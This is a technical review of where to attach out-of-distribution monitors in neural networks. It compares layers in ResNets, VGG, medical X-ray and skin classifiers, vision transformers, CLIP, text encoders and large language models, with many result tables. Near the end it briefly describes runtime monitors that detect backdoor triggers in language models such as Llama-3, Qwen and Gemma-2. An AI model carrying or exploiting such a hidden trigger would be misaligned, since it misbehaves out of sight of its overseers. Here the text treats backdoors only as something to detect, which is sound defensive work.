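Most monitors use the output of the penultimate layer. Training shapes this output so that one linear step can tell the classes apart, which makes what the network has learned about the classes easiest to use there. The output is also small, with 512 numbers in the ResNet-18 for skin photographs. The first convolutional layer of that network outputs 64 maps of 112 × 112, or about 800,000 numbers, but averaging each map leaves only 64, so size is a weaker reason to choose the penultimate layer than these counts suggest.

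The main reason to try a layer other than the penultimate one is that classification training does not encourage a network to preserve features that don't help separate the classes. A network trained to tell moles, melanomas and carcinomas apart may therefore lose a feature that would reveal psoriasis. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) argued that features that separate the classes well may be poor at separating the training data as a whole from everything else. They projected the features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 onto two dimensions. At the penultimate layer, the known test images formed ten small clusters, and a detector would have to separate the OOD images from each of them. At an earlier layer, the known images formed a single cluster with the OOD images around it.

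### Neural collapse

Late in training, a classifier's feature vectors tend towards a regular pattern that Papyan and colleagues described in 2020 under the name neural collapse. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list four properties:

1. The vectors of each class gather around the class mean, and the variance within classes shrinks towards zero.
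2. The class means, measured from the mean of all vectors, become equally long and spread as far apart as possible.
3. The final layer's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
4. Classification comes down to picking the nearest class mean.

When the means of $K$ classes are spread as widely as possible, every pair has a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$. The means of the three skin classes would therefore form an equilateral triangle, 120° apart as seen from its centre, and the means of ten classes would be about 96° apart.

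Full collapse occurs only if training continues long after the network has stopped making errors on its training images, but Kim and Yoon note that the trend is visible earlier in many networks. The trend also extends to layers before the penultimate one, and Harun and colleagues report that the number of classes, the image resolution and the use of data augmentation all affect how far it extends.

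When a layer maps all training images of a class close to one point, which is called neural collapse, an input that lands anywhere else is easy to detect. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) uses this to explain why known inputs cluster and OOD inputs deviate from the clusters, and *NECO* (2023) cites an earlier finding that collapsed models are better at OOD detection. Harun and colleagues compared the layers of a VGG17 convolutional network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, using four OOD datasets. More collapsed layers tended to detect OOD inputs better, with a correlation of 0.77. Collapse tends to increase with depth, so this favours late layers, but something else that changes with depth could be responsible for the better detection.

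The four properties describe training images, not where an unfamiliar input lands. A far OOD input, such as a photograph of a car park, shares few of the cues that move an image towards one of the corners, so it should end up away from all of them. A near OOD input may share most of those cues. A network that maps thousands of different moles to nearly the same vector has discarded the differences between them, and it may map a skin tag to that vector as well. Collapse should therefore help detect far OOD inputs, but near ones can become hard to distinguish from a known class. An earlier layer might not catch the near ones either, because a skin tag and a mole also have similar colours and textures.

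### What the best hidden layer could gain

Guglielmo and Masana measured how much a better choice of layer could improve detection. They computed the energy after every layer and used an oracle to select the hidden layer with the highest AUROC. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, energy on the logits reached an AUROC of 87.58% for near OOD and 91.21% for far OOD, while the oracle's choice reached 90.25% and 96.00%. The gain was largest for house numbers (91.8% to 98.5%) and smallest for CIFAR-100 (86.4% to 88.2%), whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10.

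These gains may not be achievable in practice, because the oracle uses the OOD test images to choose both the layer and the direction of the score. With thousands of test images, the gains are unlikely to be due to chance, but they show how well a layer can perform when the novel inputs are known in advance. When Guglielmo and Masana replaced the oracle with a score that aggregates the energies of all layers, it performed worse on average than the logits.

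Their results for other convolutional networks are less uniform:

| Network | Training data | Near OOD: logits | Near OOD: best hidden layer | Far OOD: logits | Far OOD: best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 87.58 | 90.25 | 91.21 | 96.00 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 80.91 | 71.57 | 79.77 | 86.08 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet-200 | 82.50 | 86.72 | 90.86 | 76.13 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K | 75.89 | 79.04 | 89.47 | 89.75 |
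| EfficientNet-B7 | CIFAR-10 | 97.39 | 87.43 | 98.91 | 99.74 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | CIFAR-100 | 87.46 | 84.21 | 86.91 | 99.80 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | ImageNet-200 | 75.02 | 78.83 | 86.53 | 93.02 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | ImageNet-1K | 65.16 | 85.24 | 81.65 | 94.49 |

The oracle chooses only among hidden layers, so it can do worse than the logits, as it does in four of these sixteen comparisons. Three of the four involve near-OOD data, which differs from known images mostly in features that late layers represent. The scoring rule may also contribute, since training gives energy a clear meaning only at the logits. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that, in pretrained networks, using a single intermediate layer instead of the final one brought small and inconsistent gains at best.

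Hidden layers did much better on corrupted images. Guglielmo and Masana tested the CIFAR-10 network on 19 types of corruption, including noise, blur and fog. The oracle's layer beat the logits on every one, with an average AUROC of 93.9% against 78.1%, and reached 99.7% on Gaussian noise. The first layers seem good candidates here because they respond to edges and other local patterns, which a corruption alters directly. But if a noisy picture of a mole should still count as a mole, a layer that separates noisy pictures from clean ones this well will cause a false alarm on almost every noisy one.

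Guglielmo and Masana also tried to make the hidden layers more dependable by adding a training loss at every hidden convolutional layer. The loss lowers the energy of known images and raises the energy of images from a second dataset, ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, the AUROC on far OOD data rose to 98.5%, compared with 90.4% for the oracle on a network without the extra loss, but classification accuracy fell from 82.3% to 78.2%. The benefit did not extend to all corruptions. For JPEG-compressed images, the AUROC was 61.5%, compared with 73.3% for energy on the logits of an ordinary network.

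### Does the best layer stay the same?

Abdelzad and colleagues averaged the absolute activations in each channel at every layer, then trained a one-class support vector machine on each layer's averages to learn a boundary around the training data. They measured how well each layer's boundary separated in-distribution test images from one out-of-distribution (OOD) dataset and kept the layer with the lowest error. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the thirteenth residual layer was best for all four OOD datasets they tried. For a VGG-16 trained on the same data, they chose the second convolutional layer. They concluded that the best layer is always an early one, and that it depends on the network and its training data but hardly on the OOD data.

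Three of the four OOD datasets used by Abdelzad and colleagues, however, consist of larger photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. In *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) point out that earlier studies, including this one, often shrank images by linear interpolation, which leaves artefacts that make the images easy to detect. An early layer is well suited to detecting such artefacts. When Wang and colleagues ran the method on a VGG-16 with a cleaner way of resizing, its AUROC was 87.1% for shrunken ImageNet photographs and 88.0% for pictures of scenes, compared with 95.9% and 98.2% in the original study. Resizing cannot explain the whole difference, because the AUROC for pictures of house numbers, which are already the right size, also fell, from 97.3% to 91.7%. Wang and colleagues had also used a different OOD dataset to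 choose the layer.

Wang and colleagues trained their own one-class detectors at all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16. They tested each one on a mixture of scenes, ImageNet photographs, house numbers, textures and plain-coloured images, with these AUROCs in per cent:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR-10 | 60.2 | 78.1 | 89.6 | 89.0 | 83.9 | 81.1 | 78.0 | 70.5 | 66.0 | 71.6 | 83.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
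| Trained on CIFAR-100 | 51.9 | 70.1 | 83.7 | 82.6 | 79.7 | 77.1 | 76.2 | 69.6 | 72.4 | 70.4 | 62.7 | 37.8 | 73.5 |

The last layer works best for CIFAR-10 and the third layer works best for CIFAR-100. Adjacent layers can also give very different results. On CIFAR-100, layer 12 scores well below chance, while layer 13 scores 73.5%.

Separating the OOD datasets explains the dip in the middle. On the CIFAR-10 network, the first seven detectors caught most of the images of house numbers, textures and plain colours, while the last two caught most of the scenes and ImageNet photographs. Layer 5 was best for house numbers and the last layer was best for scenes, contrary to what Abdelzad and colleagues concluded.

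To avoid choosing a single layer, Wang and colleagues standardised the features at each layer, ran a detector on every layer and used the highest novelty score. They also fine-tuned the network together with the detectors, so the method is not purely post-hoc. Its mean AUROC over the five OOD datasets was higher than that of the four competing methods for all six combinations of network and training data. On scenes alone, however, it often did worse than competing methods. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, it scored 65.3% on scenes, ten points below maximum softmax probability. Because the method uses the highest score, a false alarm at any one layer is enough to flag an image as novel. Its high averages are largely due to textures and plain colours, which the methods that use late layers often missed.

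### Chest X-rays

Anthony and Kamnitsas tested how the choice of layer affects out-of-distribution detection with the Mahalanobis distance on medical images. They averaged the feature maps and computed a score after every module of a ResNet-18, counting each convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU and addition as a separate module.

Their first experiments used artificial defects. The network learned to tell chest X-rays with an enlarged heart from those with a collapsed lung, and the OOD images were held-out X-rays with a grey square at a random position. The squares were easier to detect in earlier layers, and the last hidden layer did poorly. White rings were easiest to detect at different depths from the squares.

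Two further experiments used real differences between patients. One network learned to recognise fluid around the lungs from X-rays without pacemakers, catheters or other support devices, and X-rays with pacemakers served as OOD data. The other learned the same task from men's X-rays only, with women's as OOD data. Neither shift involves a new diagnosis. Hong, Yue and colleagues' 2024 survey, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, classes such cases as changes of cohort (the group of patients) and treats an X-ray with an implant as OOD for a model trained on X-rays without any.

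| Network | OOD data | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | Mahalanobis, best module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | pacemakers | 58.4 | 57.1 | 75.1 (module 51) |
| ResNet-18 | unseen sex | 57.0 | 55.6 | 72.2 (module 44) |
| VGG-16 | pacemakers | 58.3 | 55.8 | 76.4 (module 40) |
| VGG-16 | unseen sex | 56.6 | 55.2 | 76.3 (module 43) |

In Anthony and Kamnitsas's experiments, a monitor at the last hidden layer, the usual choice, would have done little better than guessing, while the best module in the same network scored 17 to 21 points higher. They picked that module with an oracle that had access to the OOD images, as Guglielmo and Masana did. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring rule, because Anthony and Kamnitsas did not normalise the vectors. Müller and Hein later found that normalising improves Mahalanobis scores on penultimate features, so the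 last hidden layer might do better with it.

When Anthony and Kamnitsas divided the ResNet-18 into four parts for their multi-branch detector, pacemakers were easiest to detect in the fourth part and patients of a sex not seen in training in the third, so the best modules were not especially early ones. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026), which studies a medical model that combines images and text, also finds that the useful depth changes with the imaging modality.

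### Before or after the ReLU

Anthony and Kamnitsas generally got a higher AUROC after a ReLU than after the convolution and batch normalisation before it, in both the artificial and the real experiments. When they summed the scores within each of the four parts of the ResNet-18, using only the ReLU outputs raised the pacemaker AUROC by 0.1 to 2.6 points. On the VGG-16, it rose by 0.8 to 4.6 points.

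The likely explanation is that positive and negative filter responses cancel when averaged, unless a ReLU is applied first. For example, if a filter detects vertical edges by subtracting each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, its output on a row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 is 0, 1, 0, −1, 0. The average is 0, the same as for a blank row, because the responses to the two edges of the bright patch cancel out. A ReLU sets the −1 to zero, which raises the average to 0.2 and distinguishes the row from a blank one.

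The same thing happens with any convolution. Apart from the effects of borders and skipped positions, the average of its output depends only on the averages of its input maps, and batch normalisation only rescales and shifts the result. A monitor that averages the maps before the ReLU therefore gets almost no information beyond the averages one step earlier. This applies only to averaging, since a monitor that takes the maximum of each map can detect the edge before or after the ReLU.

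### Choosing a layer without OOD data

The oracle and the method of Abdelzad and colleagues both need OOD images to choose a layer. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, make substitutes from the training images. They cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the tiles, which destroys the object but keeps its parts.

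Their score is the average strength of a block's activations, where a block is a group of layers such as a residual unit. For a block $B$ with $M$ feature maps $z_1, \dots, z_M$, it is

$$f(x;B) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sqrt{\sum_{w,h}\max\big(z_m(w,h),0\big)^2}.$$

Taking the maximum with zero has the same effect as a ReLU. A low score suggests a novel input. For each block, the method divides each training image's score by the score of a shuffled version of that image, then averages these ratios over the training set. It chooses the block with the highest average.

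The method chose the last block or one of the two before it in all six networks tested. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the second-to-last block gave an average FPR95 of 25.7%, compared with 29.7% for energy on the logits. On a WideResNet-28, the figures were 13.5% and 28.7%. The method was less effective than its competitors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On the ResNet-18, it also accepted 62.5% of scene photographs from Places365, while energy accepted 43.7%.

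The ResNet-18 also shows why relying on the direction of a score is risky. OOD images activated the filters weakly in the second-to-last block but strongly in the last, so a rule that treats weak activation as a sign of novelty works in the first of these blocks and fails in the second.

*EOOD* (2025) also uses shuffled images to choose a block, with a score based on entropy. It selected the tenth block of a WideResNet-28 trained on CIFAR-10 and the twelfth block of a WideResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each was the best block for its network in the paper's OOD tests, and neither was the network's last block. The method selected the same blocks when the images were cut into 2 × 2 or 4 × 4 tiles.

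Testing layers on shuffled images biases the choice towards late blocks. Shuffling leaves the colours and textures inside each tile intact, so the average activation at an early layer barely changes, apart from the effect of the seams. Activations differ clearly only in layers that respond to larger arrangements. This bias may suit a monitor meant to catch unfamiliar objects, but shuffled images provide no evidence about which layer would best detect a faulty camera.

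### Features that generalise and features that detect

Intermediate layers often work better for a related problem, classifying images correctly when the data shift, but this does not settle which layer is best for detection. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained linear classifiers on frozen features from different layers and tested them on shifted data. Intermediate layers often won by a wide margin. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the lowest accuracy for any group of people was 56.0% with penultimate features and 82.0% with features from the best earlier layer. Uselis and Oh trained the classifiers only on training data, but used shifted validation images to choose the layer.

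Generalisation and detection make different demands on features. A classifier should give a blurry mole the same label as a sharp one, which is easiest if the features stay the same under blur, while a monitor can warn about blur only if some feature changes. Uselis and Oh suspect that the stability of intermediate features explains their result. They measured it by comparing average squared distances between images from the same group:

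$$\text{sens}_l = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{dist}_l(\text{training},\ \text{test})}{\text{dist}_l(\text{training},\ \text{training})}\right|$$

A value of 0 means that test images are as far from the training images as the training images are from one another. For groups that were rare in training, the value was much lower at intermediate layers than at the penultimate layer.

Some intermediate layers detect shifts well in the corrupted images and the chest X-rays, despite their low sensitivity scores. This is possible because the sensitivity score adds up all directions without rescaling them. Suppose a layer has two features, with variances of 100 and 0.01, and a shift moves the second one by 0.5. The average squared distance between images rises from 200.02 to 200.27, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.001. But 0.5 is five standard deviations in that feature, so the squared Mahalanobis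 distance rises by 25 on average. A linear classifier on this layer could ignore the second feature and generalise well, while a monitor could detect the shift from that feature alone.

Harun and colleagues find a trade-off between detection and generalisation. In their VGG17, layers with more collapse tended to generalise worse (a correlation of −0.60) but detect better. However, they measure generalisation by how well a new classifier can learn new classes from a layer's features, whereas Uselis and Oh keep the classes the same and change the conditions.

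They address this by giving each task its own layer during training. They add a small network, the projector, between the feature extractor and the classifier. A loss term pushes neighbouring vectors in the feature extractor apart, which prevents collapse there, while the projector's fixed geometry encourages collapse in later layers. New tasks use the features before the projector, and OOD detection uses the energy of the final logits. The method requires control over training, so it can't be used on a network that is already trained.

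### Profiling one's own network

Since the best layer depends on the network, the training data, the scoring rule and the novel inputs, published results can suggest candidates but cannot replace measurements on the network in question. A builder can make these as follows:

1. List the shifts that should cause a warning and those that should not. For medical images, Hong and colleagues name seven sources of shift to go through: imaging modality, body area, view, image quality, acquisition protocol, target class and patient cohort.
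2. Collect or simulate some images for each shift, and resize them in exactly the same way as the known images. Retraining without one of the known classes gives a realistic test for near OOD inputs, although it tests a slightly different network.
3. Run the training images through the network and record the pooled vector after every ReLU, the penultimate vector and the logits. Fit the scoring rule that the finished monitor will use at each of these points.
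4. Score the shifted images and a set of known images that the network did not train on. Collapse can make training images look more typical than new ones, which would hide false alarms. Fix the direction of the score in advance, and leave any AUROC below 50% as it is.
5. Plot AUROC and FPR95 against depth for each shift. A layer whose neighbours also do well is safer than an isolated peak, especially if the peak moves when the network is retrained.
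6. Set one shift aside, choose a layer using the others, and record how it does on the one set aside. Repeat this for every shift.

The last step shows how much of an oracle's advantage would survive in practice. Suppose that three layers of the skin classifier gave these AUROCs:

| Shift | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty camera | 95 | 80 | 60 |
| Car park | 90 | 92 | 85 |
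| Psoriasis | 55 | 65 | 75 |

An oracle that picks the best layer for each shift averages 87.3%. A builder who has not thought of psoriasis would choose the early layer based on the other two shifts and get 55% on psoriasis. One who has not thought of the faulty camera would choose the late layer and get 60% on it, and one who has not thought of the car park would choose the early layer and get 90%. These three results average 68.3%. The middle layer is never chosen, but its worst result, 65%, is better than the worst result of either other layer, so a builder who expects unforeseen shifts might prefer it.

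Even this more cautious estimate covers only the kinds of shift that the builder thought to include. Wang and colleagues followed the procedure of Abdelzad and colleagues, using scene photographs to choose a layer of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100. The resulting detector had an AUROC of 58.1% on plain-coloured images, which hardly resemble photographs, and no test on scenes would have exposed this problem. Wang and colleagues' own detector, which used all the layers, reached 96.7% on the same images.

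## Choosing a layer in transformers and language models

A transformer splits its input into tokens (small image patches or short pieces of text) and represents each token by a vector. ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches, adds one token that stands for the whole image, and passes all 197 vectors through 12 layers. Each vector has 768 numbers at every layer. In the ResNet-18 for skin photographs, the averaged feature maps grow from 64 numbers to 512, so a poor result at an early layer may only mean that the detector had few numbers to use. A transformer's constant width removes this difference between layers. It also lets a builder attach the network's output head, which normally takes its input only from the final layer, to any other layer.

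Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it received. If $h_0$ is a token's vector before the first layer and $u_l$ is the update that layer $l$ computes, then

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + u_l(h_{l-1}), \qquad h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} u_l(h_{l-1}).$$

Each transformer layer adds its output to a running sum through a residual connection, so whatever an early layer added is still part of the final sum unless a later update cancels it. ResNets also have residual connections, but they change the number of channels several times, which interrupts the direct path. Some older text models, such as BERT, rescale the sum after every addition.

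A signal can remain in the sum but become hard to detect. In the earlier example of a feature with a variance of 0.01, a shift of 0.5 added 25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. If that feature belongs to an early layer and later layers add unrelated updates with a variance of 1, the shift is still 0.5 at the final layer, but it adds only 0.25/1.01, or about 0.25. A monitor could recover part of the signal if it can estimate from other features what the later layers added.

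Another way to recover the signal is to score the updates between layers. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the difference between consecutive layers, $\delta_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$, and divides each dimension's deviation from its usual value by that dimension's usual spread. The clearest anomalies appeared in dimensions that vary little on normal inputs, as in the example.

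Pretraining changes what "novel" means. Builders often start from a model trained on large, varied web data, so few inputs are unlike everything in its training set. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which monitors language models with sparse autoencoders, notes that this blurs the boundary between known and OOD inputs. In practice, the builder sets the boundary by choosing a list of classes, a fine-tuning set or the range of requests a service should handle. A photograph of an orchid can then count as novel even though the model has probably seen thousands of orchids.

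Broad pretraining can make detection easier because the model is likely to have the features that Li and colleagues' small classifier lacked for telling dogs from cats. The builder still has to find the layer where those features are easiest to use.

### The final layer in pretrained vision models

*Mysteries of the Deep* compared layers in seven families of vision models, including supervised transformers, models pretrained without labels (DINOv2, MAE and MoCo v3), and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The known images were the 50,000 ImageNet-1K validation images, and the OOD images showed plants and animals (iNaturalist), scenes (SUN and Places) and textures.

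The comparison trained nothing. For classifiers, it fed each layer's output into the model's own classification head and used the maximum softmax probability. For CLIP and similar models, it used the projection that normally maps the final layer into a space shared with text. A text encoder turns a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a tench", into a vector $T_k$ in that space. If $I_l(x)$ is the projected image vector from layer $l$, the score is

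$$S_l(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{\cos(I_l(x),\,T_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(I_l(x),\,T_j)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. This score, called maximum concept matching (MCM), is the maximum softmax probability with cosines in place of logits, and a low value suggests a novel input.

For most models, the final layer had the highest AUROC and the lowest FPR95. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, AUROC rose steadily with depth. But DINOv2 had a lower FPR95 at layer 3 than at its final layer, some early layers did well in a CLIP model built on a ResNet-50, and middle layers had a slight advantage in MAE and MoCo v3.

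The final layer is the best single layer, but it still misses many novel images. With CLIP's ViT-B/16, its AUROC averaged 90.8% on the four OOD datasets, but its FPR95 was 42.3%, meaning that more than two in five novel images passed as known. AUROC was lowest on Textures, at 86.2%, compared with 94.6% on iNaturalist. On two near-OOD datasets, it fell to 73.5% for NINCO and 62.7% for SSB-Hard.

The scoring rule mattered more than the dataset. On the same final layer and the same four datasets, average AUROC fell to 84.2% when the largest logit replaced MCM, to 73.8% with the entropy of the class probabilities, and to 36.2% with energy, which is well below chance. A layer-by-layer profile computed with energy might have looked very different.

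### Does a borrowed head handicap the earlier layers?

An output head is trained on the final layer's activations. If an earlier layer encodes the same information differently, the head will produce poor outputs from it, and the layer will look worse than it is. *Mysteries of the Deep* includes two further measurements that are relevant to this problem, although their purpose was to explain why combining layers helps some models more than others.

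The first is SVCCA, a measure of how similar two layers are. It reduces each layer's activations to their main directions of variation, then finds the weighted sums of one layer's features that correlate most strongly with weighted sums of the other's. Because the weights can take any value, two layers count as identical if one is a rotated or rescaled version of the other. As layers got further apart, similarity dropped sharply in CLIP models but more slowly in supervised models, whose layers are therefore more redundant.

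The second is top-1 agreement, the share of images for which the borrowed head predicts the same class from two different layers. This measure showed the reverse pattern. The layers of CLIP's ViT-B models agreed over wide ranges of depth, though less so in the larger ViT-L/14. In supervised transformers and MoCo v3, a layer's predictions hardly matched those of distant layers.

So the supervised models have layers that contain similar information but give different predictions when the head is applied to them. We would expect this if the arrangement of the features changes more between layers than the information does. Suppose a head chooses class A when the first of two features is larger than the second, and class B otherwise. If an earlier layer has the same two features in swapped order, SVCCA gives the maximum similarity of 1, but the predictions from the two layers never agree.

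A detector fitted separately at each layer would not have this problem. If an earlier layer's vectors are $Az$ for some invertible matrix $A$, their mean is $A\mu$ and their covariance is $A\Sigma A^\top$, and the squared Mahalanobis distance is unchanged:

$$(Az-A\mu)^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(Az-A\mu) = (z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

Real layers are not exact linear copies of one another, and SVCCA ignores minor directions of variation, where a novel input may stand out most. But the argument shows how a layer can fail when paired with a head trained on another layer and still be useful to a distance-based monitor.

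The class probabilities also support this. In supervised models, the borrowed head gave nearly equal probabilities to all classes at early layers and became confident only near the last ones. When the output is almost uniform, the maximum softmax probability varies little between inputs, so it is a weak detection score even if the layer contains useful information. In CLIP, confidence rose more gradually. The broad agreement between CLIP's layers is harder to interpret, because two layers that assigned every image to the same class would agree perfectly without detecting anything.

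The borrowed projection is especially doubtful for the ResNet versions of CLIP. Their layers differ in width, so the comparison inserted a random linear map to make the widths match. Such a map roughly preserves the distances between images, but there is no reason to expect it to preserve the match between images and text, which MCM measures. The good results from early layers of the ResNet-50 may therefore be weak evidence of where the information is.

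In *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2023) fitted distance scores to each layer instead of borrowing a head. They worked mostly on text, but they also tested a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on CIFAR images and concluded that the last layer was usually the most useful. This is only a partial check, but it suggests that the borrowed head cannot be the only reason final layers do well in vision models.

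Their figures also show that the earlier layers hold information about some OOD images that the last-layer score misses. On nine of the ten OOD datasets, combining the Mahalanobis distances at all layers gave a higher AUROC than using the last layer alone, for example 100.0% against 96.6% on scenes from Places365. Several of these nine datasets consist of shrunken photographs, so resizing artefacts may explain part of the advantage, as they may have for convolutional networks. The exception was CIFAR-10, which closely resembles the known images. There the combination reached only 82.9%, against 96.0% for the last layer.

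### Medical images

The final layer's advantage did not extend to two kinds of medical image. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* applied the same borrowed-projection procedure to UniMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. Early layers detected OOD images best for MIDOG, a collection of cell images cut from stained tissue slides, while middle layers were best for OASIS, a collection of brain MRI scans.

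The near-OOD images for MIDOG come from other cancer types, other species and other slide scanners. Many of these differences affect colour and texture, which early layers represent most directly. *Mysteries of the Deep* found that in CLIP's ViT-B/16, concepts such as colours and textures were most prominent in layers 2 to 5, and objects and activities in layers 9 to 12. A model that sorts web photographs by their objects doesn't need to distinguish between two tissue stains, so its final layer may not preserve the difference.

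The brain scans are weaker evidence against the final layer than they first appear. These are the final layer's AUROCs with MCM, for UniMedCLIP and for a second medical model:

| Model | Tissue (MIDOG), near | Tissue (MIDOG), far | Brain (OASIS), near | Brain (OASIS), far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniMedCLIP | 50.5 | 84.3 | 55.2 | 8.6 |
| BioMedCLIP | 52.7 | 46.3 | 90.4 | 49.0 |

An AUROC of 8.6% means that the far-OOD images almost always matched the prompts more decisively than the known brain scans did. The final layer could tell the two groups apart, but the score ranked them in the wrong order, and reversing it would give 91.4%. The layer comparison averages the near-OOD and far-OOD results, which for the final layer are 55.2% and 8.6%. That average is 31.9%, so even a layer that contained no information would have beaten the final one, with 50%. The result for tissue slides does not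 have this weakness, because the final layer's average there is 67.4%.

MCM can rate a foreign image as more familiar than a known scan because softmax depends only on the differences between the cosines. OASIS had only four prompts, including "a healthy brain MRI". If a known scan matches all four well, with cosines of 0.40, 0.39, 0.39 and 0.38, its MCM score at a temperature of 1 is 25.3%. A foreign image that matches them all poorly, with cosines of 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, would score 26.9%. When the prompts are few and similar, the absolute cosine or a distance from known scans may be a better basis for comparing layers.

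### Text classifiers

For text, Darrin and colleagues found that the last layer was rarely the best. They fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa models on classification tasks in English, French, German and Spanish, with between 2 and 77 classes. Inputs from a different dataset in the same language served as OOD data, which gave about 180 pairs of datasets. They scored every layer with three rules:

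- The Mahalanobis distance used a separate covariance matrix for each class.
- Cosine similarity compared the input with the most similar training vector.
- Integrated rank-weighted (IRW) depth projected the vectors onto many random directions. In each direction it counted the training vectors of a class on either side of the input and took the smaller share, so an input at the edge of the class got a low average.

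An oracle that knew the best layer for each pair would have gained the following over the usual choices, in AUROC:

| Rule | Logits | Last layer | Best layer, chosen by the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 71 | 92 | 95 |
| Cosine similarity | 81 | 92 | 97 |
| IRW depth | 73 | 66 | 90 |

With the first two rules, the last layer is rarely the best but usually close. The oracle gains three to five points over it, while the standard deviation across pairs is about ten. The logits do worse than the last layer with these rules, so they are not a safe alternative. With IRW depth, the last layer is a poor choice and the oracle gains 24 points. Whether to use the last layer in a text model therefore depends on the scoring rule.

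No other fixed layer is an obvious replacement. Darrin and colleagues fine-tuned a model to tell positive from negative film reviews and tested it on four other datasets. How well each layer detected OOD inputs varied considerably from one OOD dataset to the next.

The contrast with vision models may come from the task. A sentiment classifier only has to separate positive texts from negative ones, so fine-tuning does little to preserve information about the subject in its last layer. A question about geography or a newsgroup post about motorcycles differs from a film review mainly in subject and format, which earlier layers may represent more clearly. A model that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes has to preserve far more distinctions in its last layer. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate the number of classes from the other differences between text and images.

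### Large language models

Unlike the text encoders above, which end in a classifier with a fixed list of classes, a large language model predicts the next token. A monitor usually has to determine whether a request is within the intended scope before the model answers. Recent designs differ in which layer they read.

Some methods fix a late layer in advance. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a guardrail for software built on language models, averages the token representations from the second-to-last transformer layer. It scores the average by Mahalanobis distance, with safe and unsafe training prompts as the two classes. It calls this layer "penultimate", whereas Darrin and colleagues use the same word for the last encoder layer or the logits. A layer's index is therefore more reliable than its name for copying a design, though indices can also be ambiguous because some authors count the token embeddings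 as layer 0.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses final-layer features to warn when a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model is about to fail. In these models, a linear map turns each final-layer token into one action in a planned sequence, so the final layer has the same role as the penultimate layer of a classifier. The monitor measures a separate Mahalanobis distance at each position in the sequence, which worked better than treating all positions alike. The features also contain noise unrelated to what the robot observes, so the monitor scores a noise-free version of them.

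Other designs search for the best layer. *SCOPE* (2026) searches the layers of a frozen language model for the one where supported and unsupported requests are easiest to tell apart, then builds a rejection rule on that layer. This search requires examples of both kinds of request, so it carries the same risk as in image classifiers. A layer chosen using unsupported questions about cooking and sport may be poor at catching unsupported questions about insurance.

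*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses no labels. It fits the Mahalanobis distance and a trained detector called ReSCOPED to the averaged hidden states of frozen Qwen3 models, using user requests from CLINC150 and film reviews from SST. The score can update as the model reads the prompt. Early scores are unstable because they are based on only a few tokens, but they become more reliable near the end of the prompt.

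In a language model, the final layer's vector at the last position may be less informative about the subject of a text than a vector from the middle of the network. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) applies OOD scores to language models by treating next-token prediction as classification, with each token in the vocabulary as a class. Seen this way, the final layer's task at each position is to separate possible next tokens, not subjects. Two requests that both end in "answer yes or no" call for the same few next tokens, even if one concerns a bank account and the other a skin rash.

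The best layer for detection seems to vary between models. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* looked for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The backdoor signal was strongest in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma-2. The method therefore monitors all layers.

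Work on hallucination, in which a model produces fluent but false or unsupported statements, gives more detailed profiles. The task is different, since a model can hallucinate about a familiar subject, but the monitors read the same hidden states:

- *HIDE and Seek* (2025) tested all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B and all 42 of Gemma-2-9B with a score based on the statistical dependence between hidden representations. Performance was almost flat, with a slight peak near the middle.
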